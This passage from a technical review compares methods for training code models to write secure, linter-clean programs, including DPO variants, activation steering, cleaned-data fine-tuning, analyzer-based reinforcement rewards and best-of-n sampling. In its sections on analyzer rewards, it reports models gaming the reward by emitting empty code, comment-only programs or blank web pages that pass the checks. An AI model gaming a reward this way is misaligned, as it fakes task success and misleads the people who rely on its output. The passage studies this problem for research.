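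The fifth row is a fairer test of the mask because that run used the same β and γ as SimPO, though LPO may still have had a higher learning rate. The mask cut the share of insecure programs from 32.0% to 8.0%, but it also cut pass@1 from 38.3% to 27.4%. It makes the preference loss much stronger, and the imitation term is then needed to repair the damage to correctness.

SimPO has another disadvantage on these pairs. The opening tokens that two programs share cancel exactly under DPO, but not under SimPO, because it divides by length. DiSCo's secure programs are longer, averaging 20.4 lines against 17.8 for the vulnerable ones. If a secure program has 200 tokens and its vulnerable counterpart has 174, each token of the shared opening enters the margin with a weight of 1/200 − 1/174, or −0.00075. SimPO then rewards the model for making that token less likely, about 15% as strongly as it rewards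 making a repair token more likely. The mask removes this side effect. The side effect can't be the main explanation for the results in the table, though, since DPO doesn't have it and did no better.

LPO had the lowest rate of insecure programs in 15 of the 16 combinations of four models and four security benchmarks. Its effect on correctness was less consistent. For Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 27.4% to 37.1%, and LPO then lowered it to 28.7%. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that LPO also improves general coding, but that improvement comes mainly from the supervised fine-tuning stage. Manual inspection showed that the trained models sometimes add error handling and replace simple functions with roundabout alternatives.

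LPO also worked better on some weaknesses than on others. The analyzers found 32 types of weakness in the original StarCoder2's programs. LPO eliminated eight of them, and SafeCoder eliminated one, SQL injection. LPO didn't eliminate SQL injection, perhaps because DiSCo has too few consistent examples of it. LPO reduced the two most common types, operating system command injection and hard-coded passwords, but didn't eliminate them. GPT-4o often wrote passwords into the login code of DiSCo's "secure" programs, so StarCoder2 probably learned to do the same from those programs.

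Other researchers have localized the loss in the same way for functional errors. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, describe two such methods from 2025. Focused-DPO concentrates the DPO loss on stretches of code where errors are likely, and Target-DPO limits the updates to targeted regions. Nechnech and colleagues split programs into functions and label each function by running tests on it. For ordinary bugs, researchers can thus use tests to identify which tokens are at fault more reliably than by marking everything that differs between the two programs.

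### Secure programs that do not work

ProSec and LPO both measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, a method that had made SVEN look better than it was. LPO also used different prompts for the two, asking for a security analysis before the code on security tasks but only for code on HumanEval. Because a valid Python program that does nothing would count as secure, StarCoder2's pass@1 of 38.9% on HumanEval reveals little about whether the programs behind the 11.4% work.

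Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, scored both properties on the same programs. Their effective safety rate gives each secure program a score from 0 to 1 for how well it works, gives each vulnerable program zero, and averages over all tasks. These are their results for Code Llama 7B on the security benchmark CyberSecEval:

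| | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs | 64.5% | 79.1% | 77.0% |
| Functionality score | 36.3% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Effective safety rate | 21.0% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

ProSec's model wrote more secure programs than the original model, but less than half as much useful secure code. An ordinary benchmark would hardly have revealed this loss. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, both models had a pass@1 of 26.0%. Only the drop in pass@10, from 57.3% to 34.8%, was a sign of the loss.

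Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they had to retrain ProSec themselves for one of their three models. CyberSecEval also has no tests, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the programs worked. But their second benchmark, CWEval, has tests, and ProSec lowered the effective safety rate there too, from 19.0% to 13.6% for Code Llama. ProSec and SafeCoder both lowered the average rate across the two benchmarks for all three models.

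The way ProSec builds its data may explain this. Its ordinary pairs preserve the model's behavior on ordinary tasks, which HumanEval measures. On security tasks, the preferred program only has to pass the analyzer and a few text filters, so a repair that removes the risky feature can be used as a good example.

SVEN and SafeCoder also broke programs that needed no repair. Dai and colleagues examined tasks for which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had originally written secure, working code. With SVEN, 59% of those programs were still secure but no longer worked, compared with 28% with SafeCoder. The share for SVEN was higher than among programs that had originally been vulnerable.

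Dai and colleagues also used a score that gives partial credit for each test passed, since all-or-nothing tests may be too harsh on programs that almost work and that a developer could easily finish. Even with partial credit, every method except CodeGuard+, which changes how the model picks tokens, scored well below the original models on the benchmark BigCodeBench. Neither re-evaluation includes LPO, so it is unclear how much of its larger security gain would remain if it were tested the same way.

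Researchers have mostly responded by changing the measure. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses sec-pass@k as its main score, which is calculated like pass@k but counts only programs that pass both the tests and the analyzer's checks. If only one of the three working programs in the earlier pass@k example is secure, the score drops from 0.30 to 0.10 at k = 1 and from 0.92 to 0.50 at k = 5.

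### Steering a model without changing its weights

Pairs can also change a model's output without training. When a model processes a program, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which differ on average between secure and vulnerable programs. Steering adds that average difference to the activations while the model writes, which should push it toward secure code.

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) built CodeSec-Pairs, a dataset of 9,342 pairs of vulnerable and secure Python programs covering five types of weakness. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each task ten times, labeled the answers with CodeQL, and paired secure answers with vulnerable ones. They based the steering directions on only the 4,260 pairs in which both programs answer the same prompt. In the other pairs, the vulnerable program comes from a prompt that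 asks for insecure code, so the activations could differ because of the prompt instead of the program.

For each program, they average the activations over all its tokens. The direction v is the mean for the secure programs minus the mean for the vulnerable ones. During generation, the activations z at every token become

$$z + \alpha \cdot \frac{v}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each activation and α sets the strength. Suppose one component of the network produces just two numbers, with means of (1.2, 0.1) for secure programs and (0.8, 0.3) for vulnerable ones. Then v is (0.4, −0.2). If the standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.5, dividing by them gives (0.5, −0.4), and a strength of 2 adds (1.0, −0.8) at every token.

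Steering tolerates pairs with unrelated differences better than a preference loss does, because it averages over the pairs. In CodeSec-Pairs, fewer than one pair in ten differs by a minimal edit, and between a fifth and a half, depending on the weakness, differ by a substantial rewrite. Over hundreds of pairs, accidental differences tend to cancel, leaving only consistent ones in the steering vector v. How programs are matched within pairs doesn't affect v, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing only ensures that each prompt contributes equally to both sides.

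Choosing where to add the direction is harder. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Yan and Yao first ranked the heads by how well a simple classifier could use their activations to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones. They then ranked the best 256 again by setting each head's output to zero and measuring how the margin between the two programs' log-likelihoods per token changed. If the margin falls, the head was supporting the secure program. The two rankings had almost no correlation. Steering the heads from the second ranking generally reduced vulnerable code much more, so a head whose activations distinguish the programs often doesn't affect the output.

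Steering toward security alone again harmed correctness. On code injection tasks, it lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 51.0% to 33.3% and the share of correct ones from 25.5% to 9.8%. Yan and Yao therefore added a second direction, computed from about another 400 pairs per weakness. In each of these pairs, both programs are secure but only one works, so the second direction separates working code from broken code without involving security. They call the combination DuoSteer, and it did better on every weakness than a single direction from vulnerable, broken programs to secure, working ones.

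### Where steering worked

Yan and Yao tested DuoSteer on 51 tasks for each weakness, or 70 for path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. CodeQL judged security and GPT-4.1 judged correctness. The last column multiplies the share of correct programs by the share of secure ones:

| Weakness | Vulnerable, before → after | Correct, before → after | Combined score |
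|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 20.8 → 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 40.7 → 79.1 |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 12.5 → 17.2 |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 38.8 → 56.0 |
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 48.9 → 43.0 |

Such a product equals the share of programs that are both secure and correct only if the two properties are independent. This hardly matters for the two successes. After steering, 96.1% of the cross-site scripting programs are secure and 82.3% are correct, so at least 78.4% must be both, compared with at most 45.1% before steering. For code injection, the share after steering could be anything from zero to 27.5%, so the table can't establish an improvement.

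The result for unsafe deserialization, which means loading stored data in a way that lets an attacker run code, is less robust than it looks. The score of 94.1 in the table comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. With ordinary random sampling, the combined score was 39.6, still far above the unsteered 9.7. The gain on cross-site scripting held up well under sampling, with a score of 74.1. Yan and Yao also used the test tasks to choose the steering strength and the number of heads. When they used separate data instead, the gains on deserialization and cross-site scripting remained, but the gain on code injection nearly disappeared.

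The benchmark has tests for three of the weaknesses, and their results support the judge's verdicts. The pass rate rose from 62.7% to 88.2% on deserialization and fell from 86.3% to 78.4% on cross-site scripting.

Security could improve little on certificate checks, because only three of the 51 original programs were vulnerable. Four were vulnerable after steering, so the gain came entirely from correctness. Steering failed on path traversal. No head's activations separated secure from vulnerable programs well, and no setting that steered individual heads reduced vulnerable code without a disproportionate loss of correctness. On a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer improved the combined score for all five weaknesses, but only the gain on cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance would explain.

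The type of repair may explain part of the pattern, though five weaknesses are too few to be sure. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the secure program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one, nearly always in the same way. For path traversal, 64% of the pairs have no clear repair pattern, so there may be no consistent difference for the average to capture. Code injection fits this explanation less well, since 58% of its repairs also replace a function, but with many different substitutes.

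*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) compares 48,000 matched pairs of programs, in which one program is secure and the other misuses cryptographic functions. In all five models it examines, the activation differences cluster strongly by type of misuse, but they have enough in common that steering along one shared direction makes generated code safer. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found it easier to steer a model toward vulnerable code than toward secure code.

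Yan and Yao compared steering with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 secure, working programs. Fine-tuning reduced vulnerable code on three of the weaknesses, but on cross-site scripting it raised the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 70.6%. These results favor steering over supervised fine-tuning. Yan and Yao didn't train a model on the pairs with DPO or a ranking loss, so their results don't show whether steering also beats preference training on the same data.

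## Alternatives: cleaned data, analyzer rewards and pairs labelled by a judge

Training on linter-labeled pairs requires a flagged program, a clean program for the same task, and a linter to label them. Other methods omit one of these, and their results help show how much each contributes. Fine-tuning on cleaned data uses no flagged programs. Reinforcement learning can use an analyzer's results directly, without pairs. The programming-tools company JetBrains used pairs but had a language model, rather than a linter, choose the better program.

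### Deleting the flagged functions

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested whether a model writes cleaner code if its training data contain no code flagged by an analyzer. They collected 4.4 million Python functions, each with a description, from public code and converted them to a standard layout. The analyzer Semgrep, running 686 rules, 582 of them about security, flagged 4.98% of the functions. Another 0.84% had syntax errors.

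They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder twice, once on all the functions and once without the flagged and broken ones. Each model then wrote 551,641 functions from the same descriptions. The share that Semgrep flagged fell from 5.85% with the full data to 2.16% with the cleaned data, and the number of findings fell from 73,251 to 22,466. The approximate counts by type follow from the percentages that Improta and colleagues report:

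| Type of finding | Full data | Cleaned data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Correctness hardly changed. Pass@1 on HumanEval was 51% with the full data and 50% with the cleaned data, a difference that chance easily explains.

This experiment is well controlled, since only the data changed and the cleaned set was only 6% smaller. A review of 114 papers on training data and code quality, by He and colleagues, found few studies that isolate a single property of the data in this way. The experiment shows that a model can learn to avoid most findings without training on bad examples labeled as bad.

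However, the most important findings fell the least. Removing flagged code keeps fine-tuning from reinforcing a bad pattern, but it doesn't teach the model that the pattern is a mistake. Many of the remaining faults probably came from the 2 trillion tokens DeepSeek-Coder was trained on before this experiment.

Some of the findings that disappeared were also harmless. When asked to hash the ID numbers of vehicle listings, the model trained on the full data used MD5, an old algorithm that is unsafe for signatures. The other model used SHA-256, which Semgrep doesn't flag. If the hash only labels a column in a table, either algorithm is adequate.

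Deleting flagged examples is practical only when an analyzer flags little of the data. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pylint flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three datasets, mostly for indentation and long lines. Deleting every flagged function would have left very little of some datasets.

### Repairing them instead

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the flagged functions and had a language model repair them. Their tool, SmellCC, runs SonarQube to locate code smells and asks DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to fix them one by one. The prompt for each of the ten types of smell includes step-by-step instructions and an example. They applied the tool to CodeSearchNet, a collection of about 450,000 Python functions. It contained 203,180 smells, two thirds of which were names that broke a naming convention. By SonarQube's count, the repairs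 removed 91.6% of the smells.

Structural faults were again harder to repair. Only 57.6% of the overlong parameter lists disappeared. SonarQube no longer reported 93.1% of the overly complex functions, but two of the researchers checked 31 of these by hand and accepted only 61.3% as fixed.

To see whether repairs preserve behavior, Xue and colleagues ran the tests of 50 projects from the collection. The tests still passed for 91.3% of the repairs, but for only 72.4% of repairs to parameter lists. Lu and colleagues discard any repair that fails a test. This isn't possible for the whole SmellCC dataset because many of the projects have no tests, so some broken repairs presumably remain. A few of these may be harmless in the dataset, since renaming a function can break the code that calls it without making the function itself wrong.

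Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the original and on the repaired data, and counted the smells in 1,000 functions that each model wrote:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Most of the drop in the last two rows comes from naming smells. For Qwen2.5-Coder, these fell from 99 with the original data to 15 with the repaired data, while overly complex functions fell from 10 to 6.

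The repaired data also improved correctness, unlike Improta and colleagues' deletions. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 at filling in a missing line was 78.7% after training on the original data and 88.3% after training on the repaired data. Xue and colleagues attribute the gain to the absence of smells, but a strong model had rewritten a large part of the dataset, so the smaller models may have learned from code that was better in other ways. A control dataset in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrote functions without removing their smells would separate the two effects.

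### Analyzer results as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, an automatic procedure scores it, and training makes programs with better-than-expected scores more likely. Nobody has to supply a better version of a flagged program. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, developed such a method, called REAL, whose reward combines an analyzer with tests:

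$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

The quality reward is 1 if the analyzer reports nothing and 0 if it reports any findings. The function reward is the share of tests that the program passes. REAL averages the two (α = 0.5). A program that crashes or has a syntax error gets −1 instead.

For maintainability, the analyzer is MyPy, which checks type annotations, the optional labels for the kinds of values a Python function takes and returns. For security, Yao and colleagues wrote detectors that trace whether a user's input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing through a safeguard. They designed the detectors to miss as little as possible, which usually means more false alarms.

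In early experiments with the quality reward alone, the model learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments. The formula explains why:

| Program | Quality only | Tests only | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no findings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, one finding | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passes half the tests, no findings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Runs but does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the quality reward, a program that does nothing scores as high as one that solves the task, and it is the safer choice because every line of real code risks a finding. Even REAL's combined reward gives a program that does nothing the same score as a working program with one finding. Multiplying the two rewards would remove the half point that the do-nothing program receives, but a working program with a finding would then score zero.

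Yao and colleagues later compared the rewards on 519 programming tasks from APPS, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. These are the results for the smallest and the largest:

| Model | Training | Pass all tests | No findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Quality reward only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | REAL | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
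| | Supervised fine-tuning | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| | Test reward only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Quality reward only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | REAL | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The quality reward ruined the small model but lowered the large one's correctness by only 2.5 points. On a set of database tasks, rewarding only passed tests cut the 7B model's share of secure programs from 88.2% to 5.9%, presumably because an unsafe query passes ordinary tests as well as a safe one.

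REAL's gain in maintainability is less impressive than the 62.0% suggests. MyPy flagged 84% of the original 7B model's programs, probably mostly for missing annotations, which a model can add without changing anything else. REAL also used the same analyzers for the reward and the final measurement. The security results are stronger, because the detectors look for more serious faults. On the database tasks, REAL raised the share of programs both correct and secure from 58.8% to 85.9%, compared with 72.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

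### How often models exploit the reward

Kadam found this kind of failure repeatedly in the literature, from trivial programs to repairs that pass an analyzer but not human review. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a model trained to write small web applications with a reward based only on a compiler and the JavaScript linter ESLint. About 74% of its applications compiled, but they displayed a blank page. The code for a "Crop Rotation Planner" starts with a plausible heading and layout, then becomes meaningless repeated words. Adding a language-model judge that rewarded code for accomplishing its task solved the problem.

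Analyzer rewards don't always end this way. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a reward from static checking alone, and correctness mostly held or improved. Dream-Coder improved on all five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 85.4% on HumanEval but rose from 82.5% to 86.2% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The study evaluated the models on correctness, so its results don't show whether findings became rarer.

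The difference may arise because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. A capable model that almost never gives an empty answer may not learn to use the loophole during a short training run. This would also fit the contrast between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-Coder models in Yao and colleagues' results.

People can notice the improvement when the reward is broader. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns, 2025) rewarded a model for scores from a library of code-quality measures. Experts who didn't know which model had written each program confirmed that quality had improved. The model also wrote correct code at least as well as a control model trained without the quality reward.

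### Pairs in which both programs work

Reinforcement learning can reward any program the model generates, including an empty one. Training on pairs largely avoids this failure if both programs in each pair pass the tests, because the preferred programs are fixed before training begins and all of them work. No term in the loss then directly makes an empty program more likely.

Both programs in a pair have to pass the tests. If only the violating program works, the pair teaches the model to prefer broken code with a clean linter report. This can happen with ProSec's pairs because they aren't checked with tests. If only the compliant program works, the preference reflects correctness as well as whatever the linter measures. When both work, REAL's formula would give them the same reward for function, so their rewards would differ only because of the linter finding.

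But a comparison between two working programs contains no information about how to solve a task, so it can't be expected to improve correctness. REAL's reward for passing tests can improve it, and the 7B model's pass rate on APPS rose by almost 8 points.

Likelihood displacement also makes the protection incomplete. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the original model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to three possible answers, and the only training pair labels the first as better than the second. Changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero, even though the preferred answer has become less likely.

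If the answer at 0.8 were an empty program, the model would now write it four times out of five. Reinforcement learning with tests would correct this, because the model would get a low reward each time it wrote the empty program. Pairwise training on a fixed dataset has no such check. An empty program is unlikely to gain the lost probability, though. In Yin and colleagues' account, that probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, which for a competent model is a real program, though it could still have the same linter finding.

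### A judge instead of a linter

Some bad code breaks no linter rule. JetBrains built Mellum, a model with 4 billion parameters, to complete code as programmers type. After supervised fine-tuning, it still tended to write long-winded code and placeholder stubs, such as a function that only raises `NotImplementedError`. A stub, like an empty program, contains very little for a linter to flag, so a linter-based reward could encourage the model to write stubs.

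Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, describe how they used DPO to discourage such output. They sampled several completions for the same input, varying how randomly the model picked its tokens, and had a language model score them. The scores determined which completions were "good" and which "bad". They also cut long examples into shorter snippets in a style they preferred. These are the results for the version of Mellum that covers all languages:

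| Benchmark | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetComplete | Exact match | 30.4% | 42.7% |
| JetComplete | KK score | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| HumanEval-Infilling | Pass@1 | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| SAFIM | Pass@1 | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| RepoBench-C | Exact match | 28.5% | 24.4% |

JetComplete is the company's own benchmark of realistic gaps in code. The KK score measures how much of a completion comes before the first line that doesn't closely match a line in the original code. Part of the gain came from the model learning when to stop, since its completions became closer in length to the code they replaced. Exact matches also rose, so the model did more than shorten its output.

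However, the gain appeared only on JetComplete. A language-model judge had also helped select that benchmark's examples and removed those with placeholders, so the benchmark probably shares some of the preferences used in training. Results were flat or worse on the public benchmarks, which JetBrains didn't filter this way. Pavlichenko and colleagues point out that these benchmarks differ from real use, and that RepoBench-C is designed for models that can read more surrounding code than Mellum can. But Mellum had the same limit before DPO, so the limit doesn't explain the drop.

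Mellum shows that DPO on pairs can change the style of a model's code without a linter, but a judge's labels are less reliable than a linter's. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's ratings of multi-line completions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50 for a language-model judge and 0.61 for the KK score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kadam adds that judges are prone to length bias, which is a problem when the goal is shorter code. A linter's label is usually right about its own rule but covers nothing else. None of the benchmarks counts stubs or linter findings, so it is unclear how much training reduced either.

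### What the flagged program adds

Yin and colleagues compared training with and without the rejected programs, using Pylint for some of the labels. They started with 120,833 working solutions to APPS tasks, some written by people and some by three large code models. For code smells, they made 9,077 pairs, each matching a solution that Pylint flagged with one free of smells. They trained six models by supervised fine-tuning on the clean solutions, by DPO on the pairs, or by both in sequence.

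For three of the models, this is the share of working programs that had no smells:

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 83.8% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 92.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 85.7% | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |

Yin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning beat DPO on all six models. Adding DPO after fine-tuning made every model less likely to produce at least one program out of five that both worked and had no smells. DPO took 555 minutes on average, compared with 116 for supervised fine-tuning.

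Yin and colleagues argue that the right training method depends on whether anyone can verify that an answer is the best possible. A program without smells can't improve on that measure, so fine-tuning a model to imitate such programs is enough. But a fast program may have a faster alternative that nobody has found, and DPO can push a model beyond the examples it has imitated. They therefore expected DPO after fine-tuning to help with efficiency, conciseness and complexity, but not with correctness, security or smells.

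The results only partly support this. Adding DPO made working programs more concise in all six models and more efficient in five. But the complexity results don't fit the theory, because five of the six models produced a working program simpler than the reference solution more often with fine-tuning alone than with DPO added.

The complexity result is still encouraging for structural rules such as R0912 (too many branches), because it suggests that models can learn to write simpler code when the training data are chosen for simplicity. Yin and colleagues measured the number of independent paths through a program, which grows with each branch, and trained on the least complex solution to each task. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's working programs that were simpler than the reference solution rose from 30.0% to 96.2%. Comparative prefix-tuning made R0912 findings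 more common, but its pairs were chosen by overall Pylint score, which gives branches little weight.

Yin and colleagues also tried mixing the two losses, giving DPO more weight as the preferred program becomes more likely. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the mixture raised the proportion of working programs that had no smells in five of six models. But those five solved fewer tasks, and all six models less often produced a program that both worked and had no smells.

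These results are stronger evidence against DPO on loosely matched pairs than against pairwise training in general. The flagged and clean solutions often came from different authors and could differ in algorithm, length and naming as well as in the smell, so comparing them gives little indication of which tokens caused the finding. Pairing the flagged program with a repaired copy of itself isolates the fault much better, so the flagged version adds more information for training.

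## Preference training compared with repeated sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several programs for the same task and the developer keeps the one with the fewest linter findings. This can produce cleaner code without any training or preference pairs, and it works with any model. Preference training is therefore worthwhile only if it does better for a similar amount of computation. In October 2026, Kadam tested DPO against this baseline on current models.

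Sampling helps because a model's attempts differ. If a model writes a working program without findings 30% of the time, four attempts have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of producing at least one. Sampling also requires a way to choose that program. Kadam's ranker discards programs that fail the examples shown in the task, then takes the one with the lowest weighted count of findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, which checks for libraries with known vulnerabilities.

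The ranker can choose an incorrect program over a correct one. Suppose the task is to write `label`, and the description gives the expected outputs for −3 and 5. The model writes one correct program with the unnecessary `else`, and another that has no findings but returns the wrong text for zero. Both pass the examples, so the ranker picks the second because it has fewer findings. Larger samples contain more such incorrect programs, which is probably why extra sampling sometimes hurts correctness. Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 96.1% of the tasks in HumanEval+ with a single program, but 90.9% when the ranker chose from sixteen.

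### Three ways of training the same models

Kadam trained two versions of Gemma 4 with LoRA. One has 31 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The other has about 25 billion, sold as "26B", and uses only 3.8 billion at a time. Each went through three kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on programs that pass their tests and have no findings.
- DPO on pairs in which both programs pass their tests and the preferred one has fewer findings.
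- Reinforcement learning, modeled on REAL, with a reward for programs that pass their tests and have no findings.

A fourth method, the analyzer loop, does not change the model's parameters. It gives the model up to three findings at a time, prompts it for a revision, and keeps the revision if it has fewer findings and still passes the examples.

Every method had the same number of model calls per task. With four calls, a trained model writes four programs and the ranker picks one, as with the untrained model. This budget excludes training, but all the fine-tuning in the study, including retraining ten published methods, cost only $5,900.

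Kadam counted maintainability issues with SonarQube on tasks from two benchmarks, RACE and NoFunEval, whose prompts already ask for qualities such as readable names or easy maintenance. These are the issues per thousand lines of code, averaged over three runs:

| | 31B, one call | 31B, four calls | 26B, one call | 26B, four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.5 | 19.2 | 28.9 | 20.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8 | 16.7 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
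| DPO | 20.6 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 12.9 | 20.2 | 14.0 |
| Analyzer loop | – | 10.2 | – | 10.8 |

In the first row, the four-call figures are for best-of-4. Differences of less than about 2.1 could be due to the choice of tasks.

The one-call columns best show how training changed the model, because they involve no ranker. DPO removed 23% of the issues on the 31B model and 16% on the 26B model. Supervised fine-tuning removed 6% and 3%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The untrained models' issue counts rose to 33.6 and 32.9 when a quality instruction was added to the prompt.

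With four calls, DPO still left about four fewer issues per thousand lines than best-of-4. This advantage disappeared with sixteen calls. The 31B model had 11.6 issues per thousand lines after DPO and 13.4 without training, a difference within the uncertainty, while the 26B model had more issues with DPO (16.7) than without it (12.8).

DPO is therefore most useful to a developer who can't generate many samples. On the 31B model, a single call after DPO achieved four fifths of the reduction that the untrained model achieved with four calls. On the 26B model, it achieved just over half.

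### Why DPO barely beat fine-tuning with four calls

The four-call results give little support to Lu and colleagues' case for contrast over imitation. DPO was ahead of supervised fine-tuning by only 1.7 issues on the 31B model and 1.4 on the 26B model, less than the uncertainty of about 2.1. (That figure is approximate here, since Kadam calculated it for comparisons with best-of-n.)

But Lu and colleagues want a model that writes clean code on its first attempt, so the one-call results are the fairer test of their claim. In those results, DPO led by 4.25 issues on the 31B model and 3.75 on the 26B model, both margins well outside the uncertainty.

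Using a linter to choose the final program removes many of the findings that better training would have prevented. Moving from one call to four removed 8.1 issues per thousand lines from the fine-tuned 31B model's code, but only 5.5 from the DPO model's. For the 26B model, the reductions were 10.0 and 7.7.

DPO may also have made each model's programs more alike, leaving the ranker less to choose from. Kadam made the programs of three untrained models more similar by lowering the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.2, and best-of-4 then left 0.6 to 2.2 more issues per thousand lines.

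This explanation doesn't fit the results at every budget. With eight calls, DPO led supervised fine-tuning on both models by more than the uncertainty. With sixteen, it led by 2.6 on the 31B model but trailed by 5.9 on the 26B model. Yin and colleagues used no such ranker, and supervised fine-tuning beat DPO at avoiding code smells on all six models they tested. So training on pairs doesn't reliably beat imitation even without a ranker, at least with the plain DPO loss.

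Kadam's DPO loss also differs from Lu and colleagues' loss. It gives no extra weight to the edited tokens, and it lacks the separate language-modeling and KL terms that Lu and colleagues add to their ranking loss. Work on functional bugs suggests that narrowing the loss to the relevant tokens can help. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that comparing whole programs can obscure which differences are critical, and it masks the correct tokens of the rejected program. *Focused-DPO* (2025) also narrows the loss and reports better correctness than standard DPO.

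In Kadam's pairs, the preferred program also need not be a repaired copy of the other, as it is in Lu and colleagues' pairs, so the two programs can differ in much more than the linter finding. The preferred program can also have findings of its own, while the examples for supervised fine-tuning have none. This puts DPO at a disadvantage unrelated to the value of contrasting good and bad programs.

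All these differences favor Lu and colleagues' method, so the four-call result is better evidence about plain DPO than about pairwise training in general. The result also comes from a single author, and a different β or learning rate might have changed it.

### Measures that the analyzers do not compute

The issue count is not an independent test of DPO, because analyzer findings determined which program in each pair was preferred, and SonarQube's count includes reports from Pylint, Bandit and Safety. Kadam therefore added measures that don't use those findings. One is cognitive complexity, which rises with nesting and with breaks in a program's straight-line flow. A language-model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a correction for length. The security benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench, count a program as successful only if it is both functional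 and secure.

With four calls for best-of-4 and DPO, the results were as follows:

| Model | Measure | Untrained, one call | Best-of-4 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | Cognitive complexity | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.73 |
| | Judge's score | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| | Working and secure, CWEval | 49.5% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| | Working and secure, BaxBench | 33.0% | 40.1% | 39.4% |
| 26B | Cognitive complexity | 9.69 | 9.91 | 9.71 |
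| | Judge's score | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
| | Working and secure, CWEval | 47.3% | 50.4% | 56.4% |
| | Working and secure, BaxBench | 30.2% | 37.1% | 35.9% |

The judge scored DPO lower than best-of-4 on the 26B model, and this is the only one of the eight differences between the two methods that exceeds its uncertainty. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated DPO lower on one model, but its scores showed no clear difference on the other. The 6-point gain on CWEval is smaller than its uncertainty of 8.3 points.

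DPO left fewer findings than best-of-4 but brought little or no improvement in the judge's score. On the 31B model, best-of-4 removed 7.3 issues per thousand lines compared with a single call, and the score rose by 0.74. DPO removed another 4.2 issues, which at the same rate would have raised the score by about 0.4, but it rose by only 0.03. On the 26B model, the score fell. The analyzer loop left the fewest issues, yet it scored only 3.94 and 3.84 on the two models, well below best-of-4. On the 26B model, it also scored below a single untrained call.

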